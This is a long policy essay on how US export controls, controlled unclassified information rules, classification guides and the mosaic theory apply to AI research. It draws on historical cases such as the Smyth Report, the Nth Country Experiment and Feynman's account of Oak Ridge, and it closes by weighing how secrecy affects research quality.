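The team would probably withhold the most dangerous answers, however, and the research exclusion covers only what it intends to publish. If those answers contain controlled details about producing a toxic agent, the team may need a licence to show them to the student. The export rules can therefore put a heavier burden on a team that withholds dangerous answers than on one that publishes everything.

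If the contract requires approval before publication, the team has probably lost the research exclusion. Before the student or the British co-author sees unpublished results, the university has to decide whether either of them needs a licence, and it may keep the student off the project until it has decided. Under the Pentagon's disclosure clause, the authors must ask for approval at least ten business days before release. The clause sets no deadline for the reply, so the paper could be delayed indefinitely.

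If the contracting officer approves the paper, it is as public as it would have been under the grant. The student can then read it in a journal, even though the university may have barred him from helping to write it. If the officer refuses, he doesn't have to describe any damage to national security, which an official would have to do to classify the paper.

Suppose the contract marks the questions, answers and scores as controlled technical information, a category of CUI. The team must then keep them on systems that meet the NIST standard and show them only to people with a lawful government purpose. The student will almost certainly have to leave the project, and the British co-author can stay only if the agency allows the team to share the data abroad. A draft that repeats the data is also CUI, so the team can't send it to a journal's reviewers.

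To publish, the team needs the agency to lift the control or approve a version without the controlled data. A paper on the method alone might come out within months. The scores could stay unpublished indefinitely, because the CUI regulation encourages agencies to lift controls that are no longer necessary but, unlike the classification rules, sets no default end date.

These contracts bind only the parties to them. Another group could use its own money to test the same commercial model on similar questions and publish the scores, so the CUI marking would mainly delay the government-funded team. If only the government had the model, no outside group could repeat the test, and the marking would keep the results from the public almost as well as classification would.

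### Arguments over a middle category

The best argument for a category between open and secret is that classification is too crude for results like these. The scores in the chemistry study would help legislators and other developers judge how dangerous the model is, but the model's correct answers could help a poisoner. Publishing everything would be reckless, while classifying the study would shut out every chemist without a clearance. CUI rules allow uncleared chemists to work on the answers while the agency releases the scores. The Corson panel accepted a similar need in 1982, when it proposed its small grey area.

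The June letters show why officials want such a power. They feared immediate misuse of a model they could not classify under the executive order because Anthropic had built it itself. Export controls let them act at once and withdraw the restriction after a review. But the restriction was extremely broad for a worry about one way around a safeguard. If Anthropic was right about the older models, the restriction also left the same weakness available elsewhere.

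Critics object that such categories tend to spread. Their best evidence comes from satellites, which Congress moved from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter arms rules. *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), by COGR, an association of research universities, reports that as a result, scientists whose work involved satellites were declining to speak at conferences abroad and turning away foreign colleagues. It adds that NASA contracts for unclassified studies of propulsion and turbulence had included restrictions on access, and that the issue had come up in a grant for environmental research.

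COGR was lobbying for its members and gave examples rather than totals, but its explanation is persuasive because individual scientists faced prison for breaking the rules and no penalty for being too cautious. AI has more uses than satellites do, so a category for AI with military applications could affect more research.

Controls on dangerous knowledge may also hinder the people trying to contain it. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel argued in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025) that rules meant to stop the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk from them. In the chemistry example, the foreign colleague who needs a licence to see the model's worst answers might be the one best able to fix them.

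The other objection is that officials can apply these controls with too little discipline. Only an authorised official who can describe the damage may classify information, whereas an employee or contractor can mark it as CUI by matching it to a category in the registry. Obama's order forbids the marking where there is significant doubt about whether it applies, and people who hold the information can challenge the marking, but they must go to the agency first. The government showed even less discipline with the June letters. It never published them in the Federal Register, and the public could read the first one only because Bloomberg obtained it.

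This objection is stronger than the one about scope, though officials don't always follow the classification rules, as the Air Force's complaints about errors show. It is also easier to answer, since an agency could write most of the missing rules into its own contracts. In the chemistry study, it could mark only the dangerous answers as CUI, write down the harm it expects and set a date for review. The Pentagon would also have to accept that the rest of the project can be fundamental research even though one part is CUI.

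## How does a classification guide set the boundary of a technology's secrecy?

Agencies use classification guides to turn the general power to classify information under Executive Order 13526 into instructions that an engineer can follow when writing a report or drawing a diagram.

Classification guides matter because almost all classification is derivative. In fiscal year 2016, agencies reported 39,240 original decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones (Price, 2017, *National Archives*), or about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one. A badly drafted line in a guide can therefore affect a great many documents.

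Under the National Archives and Records Administration's *Standard Form 311* (2016), the form for reporting classification decisions, a decision counts as derivative whether it relies on a guide or on another document. The number of original decisions was the lowest since record-keeping began in 1980, and a decade earlier it had exceeded 230,000 a year. But the Federation of American Scientists (2017) warned against reading much into the drop. Fewer original decisions don't necessarily mean less secrecy, because a single one can make thousands of later documents secret.

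These are among the last figures of their kind. In a September 2018 memo, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) suspended the collection of classification statistics for that fiscal year. The Federation of American Scientists includes the memo in its list of official documents, *Information Security Oversight Office*. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) has sections on spending and on the number of officials who may classify, but none on the number of classification decisions or guides.

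### What a guide contains and who writes it

ISOO's rules for agencies, in Part 2001 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, require every guide to identify its subject, the official who made the decisions, a contact for questions, and the date of issue or last review. The guide must also state precisely which items of information are classified. For each item, it must give the classification level, a reason that cites at least one of the order's categories, and a date or event for declassification.

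Under these rules, the official doesn't have to write down the expected damage when making the decision, but must be able to do so later if someone challenges the classification or demands access. The Department of Defense's manual on the subject, *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), is stricter and requires three short statements under every classified item. "Value" explains why the information needs protection, "Damage" describes the harm from disclosure, and "Unclassified" states how, if at all, staff can discuss the subject openly.

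An official with original classification authority must approve the guide in writing. At the Pentagon, that official must normally be responsible for the programme and must have authority to classify at the highest level the guide uses. The office drafting the guide should consult technical experts and the guide's future users, and issue it as early in the programme as practical. If there isn't time, the official can record a decision in a memorandum and add it to a guide within a year.

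The drafters first check whether another programme has already classified the same information. They then look into what scientists have published at home and abroad, what other countries know but haven't published, and how much those countries know about the American work. The manual's questions include how long the United States can expect to keep its lead, which details would help a rival catch up, and whether classification can protect those details.

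For AI, these questions could rule out much secrecy. If a foreign laboratory has published a training method, classifying the same method at home protects almost nothing except the fact that the American project uses it. If foreign researchers are likely to find it within six months, the default period of ten years is far too long. In 1982, the Corson panel similarly advised against restricting a technology that a rival could get elsewhere.

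Once the official has signed the guide, staff look up each sensitive fact in it and copy its classification level and end date into their own documents. The Pentagon forbids ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret" because they leave the user to choose the level. If an item needs different levels in different circumstances, the guide lists each circumstance on its own line.

Under the federal rules, an engineer can challenge a classification by asking in writing why the information is classified, and the agency must not retaliate if the engineer acts in good faith. The agency should answer within 60 days. If it hasn't answered after 120 days, the engineer can go to the interagency appeals panel. The information stays classified in the meantime.

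### The Smyth Report and the Tolman Committee

The United States first had to sort a whole new technology this way at the end of the Second World War. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, had kept nearly all its work secret. In 1944 its director, General Leslie Groves, asked the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write an account for the government to publish once the bomb was no longer secret. The government released the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

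Smyth argued in his preface that citizens could not decide on nuclear policy without information, and that scientists and engineers would have to explain the subject to them. Groves wanted the thousands of people who had worked on the project to know what they could say when reporters and colleagues questioned them. He told them in his foreword that the book contained everything the government could release, and that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked prosecution under the Espionage Act.

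Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Groves, and two assistants checked the text against written rules. They looked for facts that would help readers understand the project or help American science. The grounds for releasing such a fact included that competent scientists already knew it, that they could work it out once they knew the bomb had worked, or that a small group in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within about a year. The reviewers therefore considered how long secrecy would keep others from learning a fact, as well as how important the fact was.

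The published report explained the physics of fission and described the main ways of producing material for a bomb. It left out the implosion design used at Nagasaki and most of the engineering and chemistry that made the factories work. But foreign governments could still learn from it which approaches had succeeded, and so avoid spending years on ones that would fail. The Soviet Union soon published a translation. An AI project would face the same difficulty, since rivals who hear that a model can do something new learn that it is possible, even if the announcement reveals nothing about the method.

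The Smyth Report didn't settle what to do with the project's thousands of technical papers, many of which had little connection to weapons. In late 1945 Groves asked Tolman to chair a committee on releasing them. Its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Harold Urey, who had all held leading scientific posts in the project.

In its report of early 1946, the committee doubted that hiding scientific information could make the country safer in the long run. If war was likely within five or ten years, there might be good reason to keep much of the science secret, but doing so would seriously weaken the country perhaps twenty years later. The right amount of secrecy therefore depended partly on when war would come, which physicists could predict no better than anyone else.

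The committee sorted the information into three classes. It recommended immediate release for much of the basic physics and chemistry, the medical and health research, and many scientific instruments. It recommended against releasing the bomb's design and the important details of how the factories produced its materials. The third class, between these two, was information whose release would probably benefit the country but needed a further decision.

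Tolman's group turned these recommendations into a guide. Senior scientists at the project's sites compared individual papers with its list of topics and recommended which papers the government should release, without having to argue the whole policy again each time. When the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear information secret by law, the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the system of guides and reviewers.

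The Manhattan Project began with everything secret, and its guide listed what could be released. Most guides under the present order instead list what is secret, and information outside them is unclassified unless an official decides otherwise. A government AI project could take either approach. If it took the wartime one, a safety paper would stay secret until a reviewer had time to read it, even if nobody could describe any harm from publishing it.

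### A specimen entry for an AI project

Suppose the government trains a powerful model on a computer cluster it owns, and an official has to decide what to classify about the cluster's cybersecurity. The entry below is an illustration, not an extract from a real guide.

The official starts with the damage test. A diagram showing where the network barriers and intrusion sensors are, and how staff have configured them, would help an intruder plan a route to the model weights. Knowing only that the cluster has barriers and sensors would help very little, because any competent intruder would assume it. So the official can describe harm only from disclosing the diagram. The Pentagon's manual supports this distinction, since its examples of information that intelligence officials normally classify include system configurations that would let someone identify and exploit a vulnerability.

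Choosing the level is harder. The manual associates Secret with the compromise of significant technological developments, and Top Secret with the release of state-of-the-art developments "vital to national security". The weights might belong in the higher group, but an intruder with the diagram would still have to get past the defences unnoticed to obtain them. Secret therefore seems right for the diagram, and if the official seriously doubts which level applies, the order favours the lower one. A lower level also lets more engineers work on the defences.

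Federal rules require the official deciding how long the diagram stays classified to look first for a date or event less than ten years away. The diagram loses most of its value when the project replaces that configuration, so the official can use the replacement as the event. The Pentagon also requires a fixed date alongside any event, in case the event never happens. If the configuration is still in use as that date approaches, an official can extend the period.

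| Part of the entry | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Item | Diagrams, settings or descriptions that show the location and configuration of the training cluster's network barriers and intrusion sensors |
| Level | Secret |
| Reason | Section 1.4(g) of the order: vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and installations |
| End of secrecy | Replacement of the configuration, or 31 December 2031, whichever comes first |
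| Value | Protects the model weights from theft and tampering |
| Damage | An intruder could avoid the sensors and copy or alter the weights, which would give a foreign military a significant technological advantage |
| Unclassified | "The project separates its training cluster from the public internet and monitors it for intrusions." |
| Neighbouring item (Unclassified) | The fact that the cluster uses access controls, encryption and intrusion monitoring, without details of their configuration |

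The guide needs a separate entry for the system's commercial products so that a purchasing clerk doesn't have to work out alone what is classified. According to the Department of Defense, officials can't classify unmodified commercial equipment, even if it is a critical part of a secret system, but they can classify its connection with that system. Anyone may therefore know that a certain firewall exists, but a purchase order showing where it sits in the cluster's network might be Secret.

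The guide will still have gaps. For example, an engineer might want to report that the defences stopped an intrusion last Tuesday. The report contains no diagram, but it implies that a sensor covers the route the intruder took. The guide doesn't deal with incidents, so the engineer can ask the contact named in it or mark the report Secret and continue working.

### How guides fail

The Pentagon's manual warns that when a guide is too vague, people interpret it for themselves and classify too much or too little. Inspections by the Information Security Oversight Office suggest that vague guides are common. In fiscal 2024, its staff examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds long-term research, and reported that all but one fell short in some way. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left the decision largely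 to the user, two failed to give a level for each item, and one didn't set proper end dates. Nine guides are too few to represent the whole government, but these requirements are basic, and each guide had an official responsible for meeting them.

A good guide also has no effect if nobody reads it. At one agency, none of the employees the inspectors interviewed used the guide or knew it existed. Its four officials with original classification authority had made no classification decision in nearly fifteen years. infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012) reports 2,362 such officials across the government in fiscal 2011. The number had fallen to 1,661 by fiscal 2024, but ISOO still thinks many of them don't need the authority.

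People who are unsure tend to mark too much as classified, because an engineer who marks a paragraph Unclassified may be blamed for a leak. Marking it Secret mainly harms people who never see it, such as a researcher at another laboratory who repeats the same failed experiment. Marking a whole report Secret is also quicker than checking each paragraph, though the order requires staff to show which portions are secret.

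It is hard to measure how often documents are over-classified. ISOO's inspectors found errors or discrepancies in 34% of the 161 classified documents they reviewed in fiscal 2024, but the most common was a missing list of sources, which shows careless paperwork rather than unnecessary secrecy. They also found that most of the hundreds of classified documents one agency reported were email replies and forwards, so some of the growth in classified documents may just come from email correspondence. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) nevertheless names over-classification as a priority, and board members argued at a public event in 2025 that it slows the sharing of intelligence.

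Slow revision is a particular danger in AI. Agencies must review their guides at least every five years, so a guide approved in December 2021, before ChatGPT was released, would only now be due for its first compulsory review. It might protect a technique that students now commonly learn and omit models that can break into computer networks. The Pentagon tells officials to review a guide sooner if the programme changes significantly, but that depends on someone noticing the change and finding time for the review. An AI project would do better with a review every six months, and an extra one whenever a foreign or commercial laboratory publishes something the guide covers.

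The five-year reviews are meant to remove secrecy that no longer serves a purpose. Agencies must send ISOO a detailed report of the results and publish an unclassified version, unless the guide or programme is itself secret. The number of guides they cancel doesn't show how much secrecy they have removed, because Pentagon officials can cancel a guide if everything in it has been declassified or if a new guide has absorbed its contents. Even after declassification, the information must go through a separate review before the public can see it. A better measure would be the number of items that each review moved to Unclassified, along with the number it added.

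Outsiders can rarely check a classification guide. Pentagon rules bar the public release of guides, even unclassified ones, because a list of harmless items may point to the sensitive parts of a programme. That concern is reasonable for a full list of a training cluster's weak points, but much less convincing for the entries that tell researchers what they are free to discuss. An agency could publish those entries separately, after checking that they don't reveal anything secret when read together. A university group that read them before accepting a contract could judge how much of its work it could publish.

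### Guidance for AI systems

The rules on secrecy in AI are at an early stage. In 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office issued its first notice on using classified and controlled unclassified information with AI. The office's posted summary describes the notice as guidance for agencies that use AI systems and tools, and doesn't mention models trained on classified documents. The executive order also leaves the status of those models unclear. If a Pentagon programme has settled the matter in its own guide, the ban on public release would normally keep outsiders from seeing the answer.

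The manual's only direct question about AI as a threat is whether an adversary could use it to piece together information about a capability. But officials might extend its rule on commercial equipment to software, including AI models. A commercial model that an agency bought and left unchanged would then stay unclassified, even on a secret network, while a version the agency had trained further on secret documents could be classified.

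A guide could classify a model at the highest level of any document in its training data. Staff could apply that rule without testing anything, but a single Top Secret report among millions of ordinary pages would make the whole model Top Secret. Testing whether the model reproduces classified material would be more precise. But even if a test finds nothing, better questions might still extract some, so an official who relied on the test would accept some risk of a leak.

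AI may also make guides easier to use. The Pentagon now asks for the contents of each guide in a spreadsheet that software can read, and Feinberg's trial of AI tools for classification could draw on these files. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, has put its consolidated guide into an online portal that its staff can search, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board. An engineer with such a tool could find the relevant entry in seconds, but the tool would not fix an entry that was vague or five years out of date.

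## Can open AI papers add up to a secret?

An agency can check every AI paper its researchers publish, find nothing secret in any of them, and still worry that together they could reveal a secret. This worry is an instance of the mosaic theory. The legal scholar David Pozen, quoted in Just Security, defines it as the idea that pieces of information of little use to the person who has them "can take on added significance" when combined with others.

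Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the idea that facts combine uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but points out that people usually offer it as an argument. An official who wants to withhold a particular document has to make a stronger claim, that a rival could combine this document with other information to work out something it couldn't work out without the document.

### The compilation clause and the court cases

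Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal. NASA's version of the rule, *§ 1203.302*, also defines a compilation as an aggregate of existing items. Fifty published papers don't qualify merely because their subject is sensitive. The official has to identify something that a reader can learn from the papers together but not from any one of them, such as the month in which a government laboratory replaced one training method with another.

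Under the clause, the combination becomes secret but the individual pieces do not. The government must also own or control the compilation, as with anything else it classifies. An official could therefore classify a survey of training methods written by agency staff, but not one written by an independent professor from the same papers. Under the previous order, which had the same clause, the Chief of Naval Operations told Navy classifiers to pay more attention to compilations, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

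Courts have accepted the theory for a different purpose, to let agencies withhold a single piece of information. In the D.C. Circuit's *Halperin v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1980), Morton Halperin wanted the CIA's fee agreements with private lawyers and the lawyers' bills. The agency released the records of its unclassified legal work but withheld the names and fees of lawyers in covert operations. It argued that an analyst could infer the size of an operation from the size of a bill. The judges found this less convincing than the case for withholding the names, but they accepted it because a minor fact, like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, may help someone fit other pieces together.

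The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the same reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The case concerned MKULTRA, a CIA project of the 1950s and 1960s that funded research on controlling human behaviour with drugs and other agents. The CIA named 59 institutions that had agreed to disclosure, but withheld the names of 21 others and of all 185 private researchers. The Court allowed this because someone who knew about the project and where the work took place could often deduce who had done it.

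In both *Halperin* and *Sims*, the agency still had the missing piece of information and could withhold it. Anyone can already read a published AI paper, so the reasoning in those cases could at most justify withholding one that hasn't been published yet.

### Quist's objection

The classification specialist Arvin Quist argues in *Classification of Compilations of Information* that officials should not classify a compilation if the compiler has added nothing of substance. He relies on a Department of Energy rule, the "keystone principle", under which nobody may divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified. If a reader can assemble a secret from unclassified parts, officials have wrongly left at least one part unclassified and should classify it. Classifying only the assembled version achieves little, because a rival can assemble the same parts.

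Quist also argues that because an unclassified item does no damage, any number of them together do none, just as zeros add up to zero. This argument fails because items that are harmless separately can do damage together. Half of a safe's combination is harmless, but the two halves together open the safe. The example doesn't refute the keystone principle, under which the official would keep one half secret.

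His practical objection is that nobody can say at what point a compilation becomes secret. He cites a puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. It is unclear whether the locations of 23 silos, or of 499, would be secret. Some classification guides made a "substantially complete" list of communications equipment secret. A clerk who had to decide whether 90% was substantially complete would be making an original classification decision without the authority to do so.

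A 1982 case that Quist describes supports him. A reporter asked the Army for the readiness ratings of its 168 major combat units. Army rules made any single unit's ratings unclassified, but an appeals court, relying largely on statements from three generals, let the Army withhold them all. However, immediately after refusing the request, the Army had changed its rules to protect the individual ratings by classifying each unit's as Confidential.

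Quist accepts that a compilation can be secret if an expert has added judgement to it, for example by picking out the reliable data. This exception is important in AI because researchers have published many ways to improve training, and a lot of them stop working on large models. A government laboratory's list of the thirty that worked would contain only public methods, but it could save a rival months of failed experiments.

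### The Nth Country Experiment

The best evidence that public sources can lead to a dangerous secret comes from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes an experiment the laboratory began in May 1964 to see whether a few capable physicists with no knowledge of weapons could design a credible atomic bomb from unclassified sources. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, started half-time. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

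The physicists had to avoid classified information and put every technical question in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint. A committee of laboratory staff stood in for the people who, in a real country, would have run the experiments and some of the calculations. The exercise assumed that the physicists' imaginary country could afford only one bomb material. They chose plutonium and the implosion method, which was harder than the design used at Hiroshima, partly because they found it a more appealing problem.

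They finished their design in December 1966, after three person-years of work. According to the National Security Archive (2025), Frank told them after their final briefing that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. It would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck.

The result bears on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and can't easily write down. These physicists reached a workable design without any contact with experienced designers. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also made no plutonium and machined no parts, and their only test was hypothetical. The experiment therefore can't show how much tacit knowledge a country would need to turn the drawings into a weapon.

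The physicists started from public knowledge but had to do original research, rather than just assemble a design from published pieces. They had a first complete design by December 1965, and after another year of calculation they reached what they called "a completely new level of understanding". Removing one paper from the library might have delayed them without stopping them. A real team could have been faster, because these physicists couldn't defend their ideas in conversation with colleagues.

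Energy Department reviewers still withhold the list of public works that the team consulted. Anyone could read the works, but the list would let a reader see which ones helped. The reviewers withhold it under the nuclear secrecy law rather than the compilation clause. The government also relied on that law in 1979, when it tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

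### Sean Gorman's maps

Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, needed much less specialised skill to combine public facts. *Dissertation Becomes Terrorist Treasure Map* (2003) excerpts a Washington Post article reporting that he had mapped every sector of American business and industry, and the fibre-optic network connecting them. All his information came from public internet sites, according to Fox News' *Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too Much*. Richard Clarke, until recently the White House's cyberterrorism chief, said that Gorman should hand the work in and get his grade, and that he and his professor should then burn it (beSpacific's *Dissertation Raises Post 9/11 Security Concerns*).

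A map like this can reveal a new relationship, such as a single building through which several banks' cables pass. A reader also needs little tacit knowledge to use it, because the location is all it provides, though an attacker would still have to get into the building. It is unclear whether the map was as dangerous as Clarke thought, and one person quoted by Fox News doubted that it was a playbook for terrorists.

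Rappaport reports in *On the Map* that Gorman proposed to publish the dissertation and put the more sensitive material in a separate report. The Department of Homeland Security later became a main client of the mapping company he founded, so the people responsible for protecting infrastructure evidently found such maps useful too.

AI research includes both kinds of information. A training recipe resembles the bomb design, because a team needs skill and much more work to use it. A list of a project's data centres, with their power lines and cable routes, resembles Gorman's map.

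### Pozen's critique and the best reply

Pozen argued in the Yale Law Journal in 2005 that the mosaic theory is by its nature especially prone to abuse, as WNYC Studios reported at the time. The court opinions contain good reasons to agree with him.

One reason is that the claim is very hard to test. In *Halperin*, the judges accepted that any prediction of harm is partly speculative, and they agreed with the CIA that a competent foreign intelligence service leaves no sign of having used a lead. Both points are true, but they mean that an agency never has to produce an example of harm. If nobody has seen any, the agency can attribute that either to its own secrecy or to the enemy's skill at hiding it.

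The FBI ran a test in the 1970s called Operation Mosaic. According to *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, FBI director William Webster wrote in 1982 that people could expose sensitive sources by combining innocuous records with other releases or with what they already knew. But the Justice Department's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018) describes the operation as a "research and public relations effort", which makes it weak evidence.

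Judges also defer heavily to agencies on these claims. In *Sims*, the Supreme Court gave "great deference" to the CIA's director because he knew "the whole picture" and judges did not. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but objected that the majority had adopted the agency's sweeping definition of an intelligence source.

The theory also has no natural limit, since almost any fact could help someone who already has the right other facts. One court applied *Halperin* to lists of drugs supplied to the physician who treats members of Congress, according to the Justice Department. Another let the FBI withhold, case by case, its notes on how it had processed requests for information (Lawfare).

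The best reply is that proof of harm would come too late, because the government can't take the knowledge back once a rival has pieced the secret together. Officials who know the secret can also see connections that outsiders can't, and they may be unable to explain them in open court without revealing it. But under *Halperin*, an agency must still give a plausible and reasonably detailed explanation, and it loses the court's deference if there is contrary evidence or a sign of bad faith.

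This reply is persuasive for a CIA legal bill, which only the agency and its lawyer have and few other people need. It is weaker for research, because other scientists lose more when a paper disappears, and another laboratory may publish the same result next month. In a 1987 case about classified lists of unclassified research titles, which Quist also describes, an appeals court accepted the theory but sent the case back, asking how many of the entries people could already read in a public catalogue. An agency worried about AI papers should have to answer the same question.

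### Too many combinations to check

A reviewer can't examine every combination of papers to see whether any adds up to a secret. Twenty published papers form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,555 groups of two or more. At a minute each, the pairs would take about three hours and the triples 19 hours. Checking all the groups would take nearly two years without a break, and a twenty-first paper would double that time.

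It is more practical for the official to start from the secret, listing the few facts whose disclosure would do damage and asking how an expert could work out each one from the open literature. Quist recommends assuming that the reader is highly qualified and knows everything related that is already public. Starting from a short list makes the task manageable, though the official can still miss a route that nobody has thought of.

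### What AI papers reveal together

Public papers cover most stages of building a language model. Architecture papers describe how to arrange its computations, and data papers describe how to collect and filter text. Scaling studies measure how performance changes with model size and the amount of data. Post-training papers explain how developers turn a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant. A skilled team with enough chips can build a capable model from these papers, but it can't learn from them how a particular government model works.

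Combining them with facts about a project can reveal more. Suppose a construction contract shows that a government project has 100,000 chips, and a budget document shows that it trained a model on them for 90 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. For a standard language model, researchers commonly estimate the number of operations as

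C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A well-known rule of thumb for economical training is about 20 tokens per parameter, so C is roughly 120 × N². The model would then have about 1.6 trillion parameters and would have learned from about 32 trillion tokens, although nobody announced either number.

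The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If the project used 100 tokens per parameter to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, the same calculation gives about 0.7 trillion parameters. Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token, which the simple formula doesn't account for. A rival would learn the rough scale of the project but very little about the model's design.

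Under the keystone principle, the official should consider classifying the number of chips or the length of the run. The scaling studies are already public, so classifying a new copy of them would achieve nothing.

Even a rival who reads all the papers will miss a good deal. The papers rarely give a leading developer's exact data mixture or the know-how its staff gain by doing the work, and they often don't reveal which published methods the developer chose. A rival also needs the chips, just as a country with a bomb design needs plutonium. The Livermore report put the cost of a typical plutonium plant at $60 million, in the prices of the time, and identified plutonium production as the weapon's main expense.

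### Aggregation by language models

Judges were already worried about computers in 1978, when an appeals court compared intelligence gathering "in this age of computer technology" to building a mosaic. Language models could put the pieces together with much less effort. The Pentagon already raises this risk in its manual on classification guides.

A model can search thousands of papers and suggest connections between fields that no single analyst knows well, but how much this helps probably depends on how easily its user can check the suggestions. If it suggests that two cables meet in a certain building, someone can go and look. But a user given twenty training recipes must still find out which ones work, and each large trial is expensive. Dobson and Selden had the same difficulty, since they didn't know their bomb would work until the laboratory told them.

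The ease of compiling public information is therefore a stronger reason to protect sites, dates and quantities than to restrict general research. It also weakens the case for classifying a simple compilation, because if a rival can produce its own version in an afternoon, hiding the government's copy mainly inconveniences American researchers.

Language models could also make the mosaic theory easier to test. An agency could give a model on an isolated computer the open literature, including the paper under review, and ask it to work out the secret, then repeat the test without that paper. If the model succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts with the paper and 14 of 20 without it, the paper would add almost nothing. If it succeeded in only 2 without the paper, the agency would have evidence for withholding it. The model must not have been trained on classified documents, and the question must not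 give away the answer. Even if the model failed, a better one might later succeed.

### When classifying a compilation is defensible

An official would have a good case for classifying a compilation of AI information if it met these conditions:

- The official can state the new fact that the combination reveals, and the damage from disclosing it, in writing for a reviewer with the right clearance.
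- Neither the individual items nor any published combination of them already reveals that fact.
- A rival would struggle to make the same compilation, because it includes an item that only the government has or expert judgement that the public items lack.
- People or models with only the open material have tried to reach the secret and failed.
- The classification covers as little as possible and ends when the fact stops being useful to a rival.

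A government laboratory's ranking of published training methods could meet these conditions if it drew on the laboratory's own large experiments, but a librarian's list of the papers describing those methods would not. If the danger comes from one unpublished result, the official should classify that result, so that its author knows what is secret and can challenge the decision.

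## What does secrecy do to the quality of research?

Executive Order 13526's conditions for classifying a result require officials to consider the damage from disclosing it, but not how secrecy will harm the research. The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, similarly complained that under the rules of its day, officials decided what to classify mainly by what they wanted to keep from other countries and gave too little thought to American progress.

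### How secrecy could harm research

The most obvious harm is that fewer people look for mistakes. Suppose that each reader of a paper has a 2% chance of noticing a serious error, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n readers notices it is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

With ten readers that is about 18%, and with 200 it is about 98%. But ten cleared specialists who each had a 20% chance would reach 89%, so skill can make up for much of a group's small size. The formula probably overstates such a group's chance, because colleagues with the same training and employer tend to overlook the same things.

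Secret programmes also divide their staff into compartments, in which people see only what they need for their own work. The official who decides what each person needs may not know enough physics or computer science to see that one team's safety depends on another team's results.

Teams that can't read each other's reports may repeat the same experiments, including the failed ones. Repeating an experiment is a useful check on its result only if someone can compare the two attempts.

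Recruitment may suffer too, since scientists build careers on published work. The Defense Science Board noted that laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it harder to hire the most capable people. One member predicted that if the trend continued, American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within a decade. The Vietnam War had turned many academics against military work by then, so secrecy was probably not the only cause. The prediction now looks too gloomy, because American engineers working in great secrecy flew the first stealth aircraft in 1977.

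Finally, the sponsor of a secret programme has unusual power over its critics. In open science, anyone with the paper and a reason to doubt it can criticise it, but the sponsor of classified work can decide which critics get access, what question they answer and who reads the answer.

### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Most of its staff did not know what the material was for. The physicist Richard Feynman writes in *Los Alamos From Below* that staff at the plant kept measuring uranium-235 incorrectly, so his Los Alamos colleague Emilio Segrè asked to go and help. The Army at first refused because it wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place.

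When Segrè did go, he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution through the plant and learned that they meant to handle purified uranium the same way. Nobody had told them that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction and give off lethal radiation.

Uranium-235 dissolved in water can start a chain reaction with only a small fraction of the amount a bomb needs, because water slows neutrons down, which makes them far better at splitting uranium. The Army officers who decided what the plant's workers needed to know had missed this themselves. They had considered the danger, but they relied on the amount needed for a bomb, which they were confident the plant would never hold.

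Feynman then inspected the plant and found more boxes of uranium on the other side of a wall from a stack Segrè had noticed. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics behind them. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them, and the colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. The plant's engineers then made their own calculations and changed their designs.

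This is one man's account, told some thirty years later, and he enjoyed a good story. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History confirms that he helped Oak Ridge engineers work out how to store material without setting off a chain reaction. The episode shows that compartmentalization can keep people from learning about a hazard they are exposed to, but not how often that happens. Knowing the physics doesn't make people safe either. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, two Los Alamos physicists who understood chain reactions very well, died after accidents with a plutonium core in 1945 and 1946.

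Feynman also ran a group of young Army recruits who used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how the bomb would explode. They had finished three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers meant. After he got permission to tell them, they finished nine problems in three months, worked nights without supervision and invented better methods. But Feynman had just replaced a supervisor who had been neglecting the work, and the group also began to run several problems through the machines at once, so the ninefold gain in speed can't all have come from lifting the secrecy.

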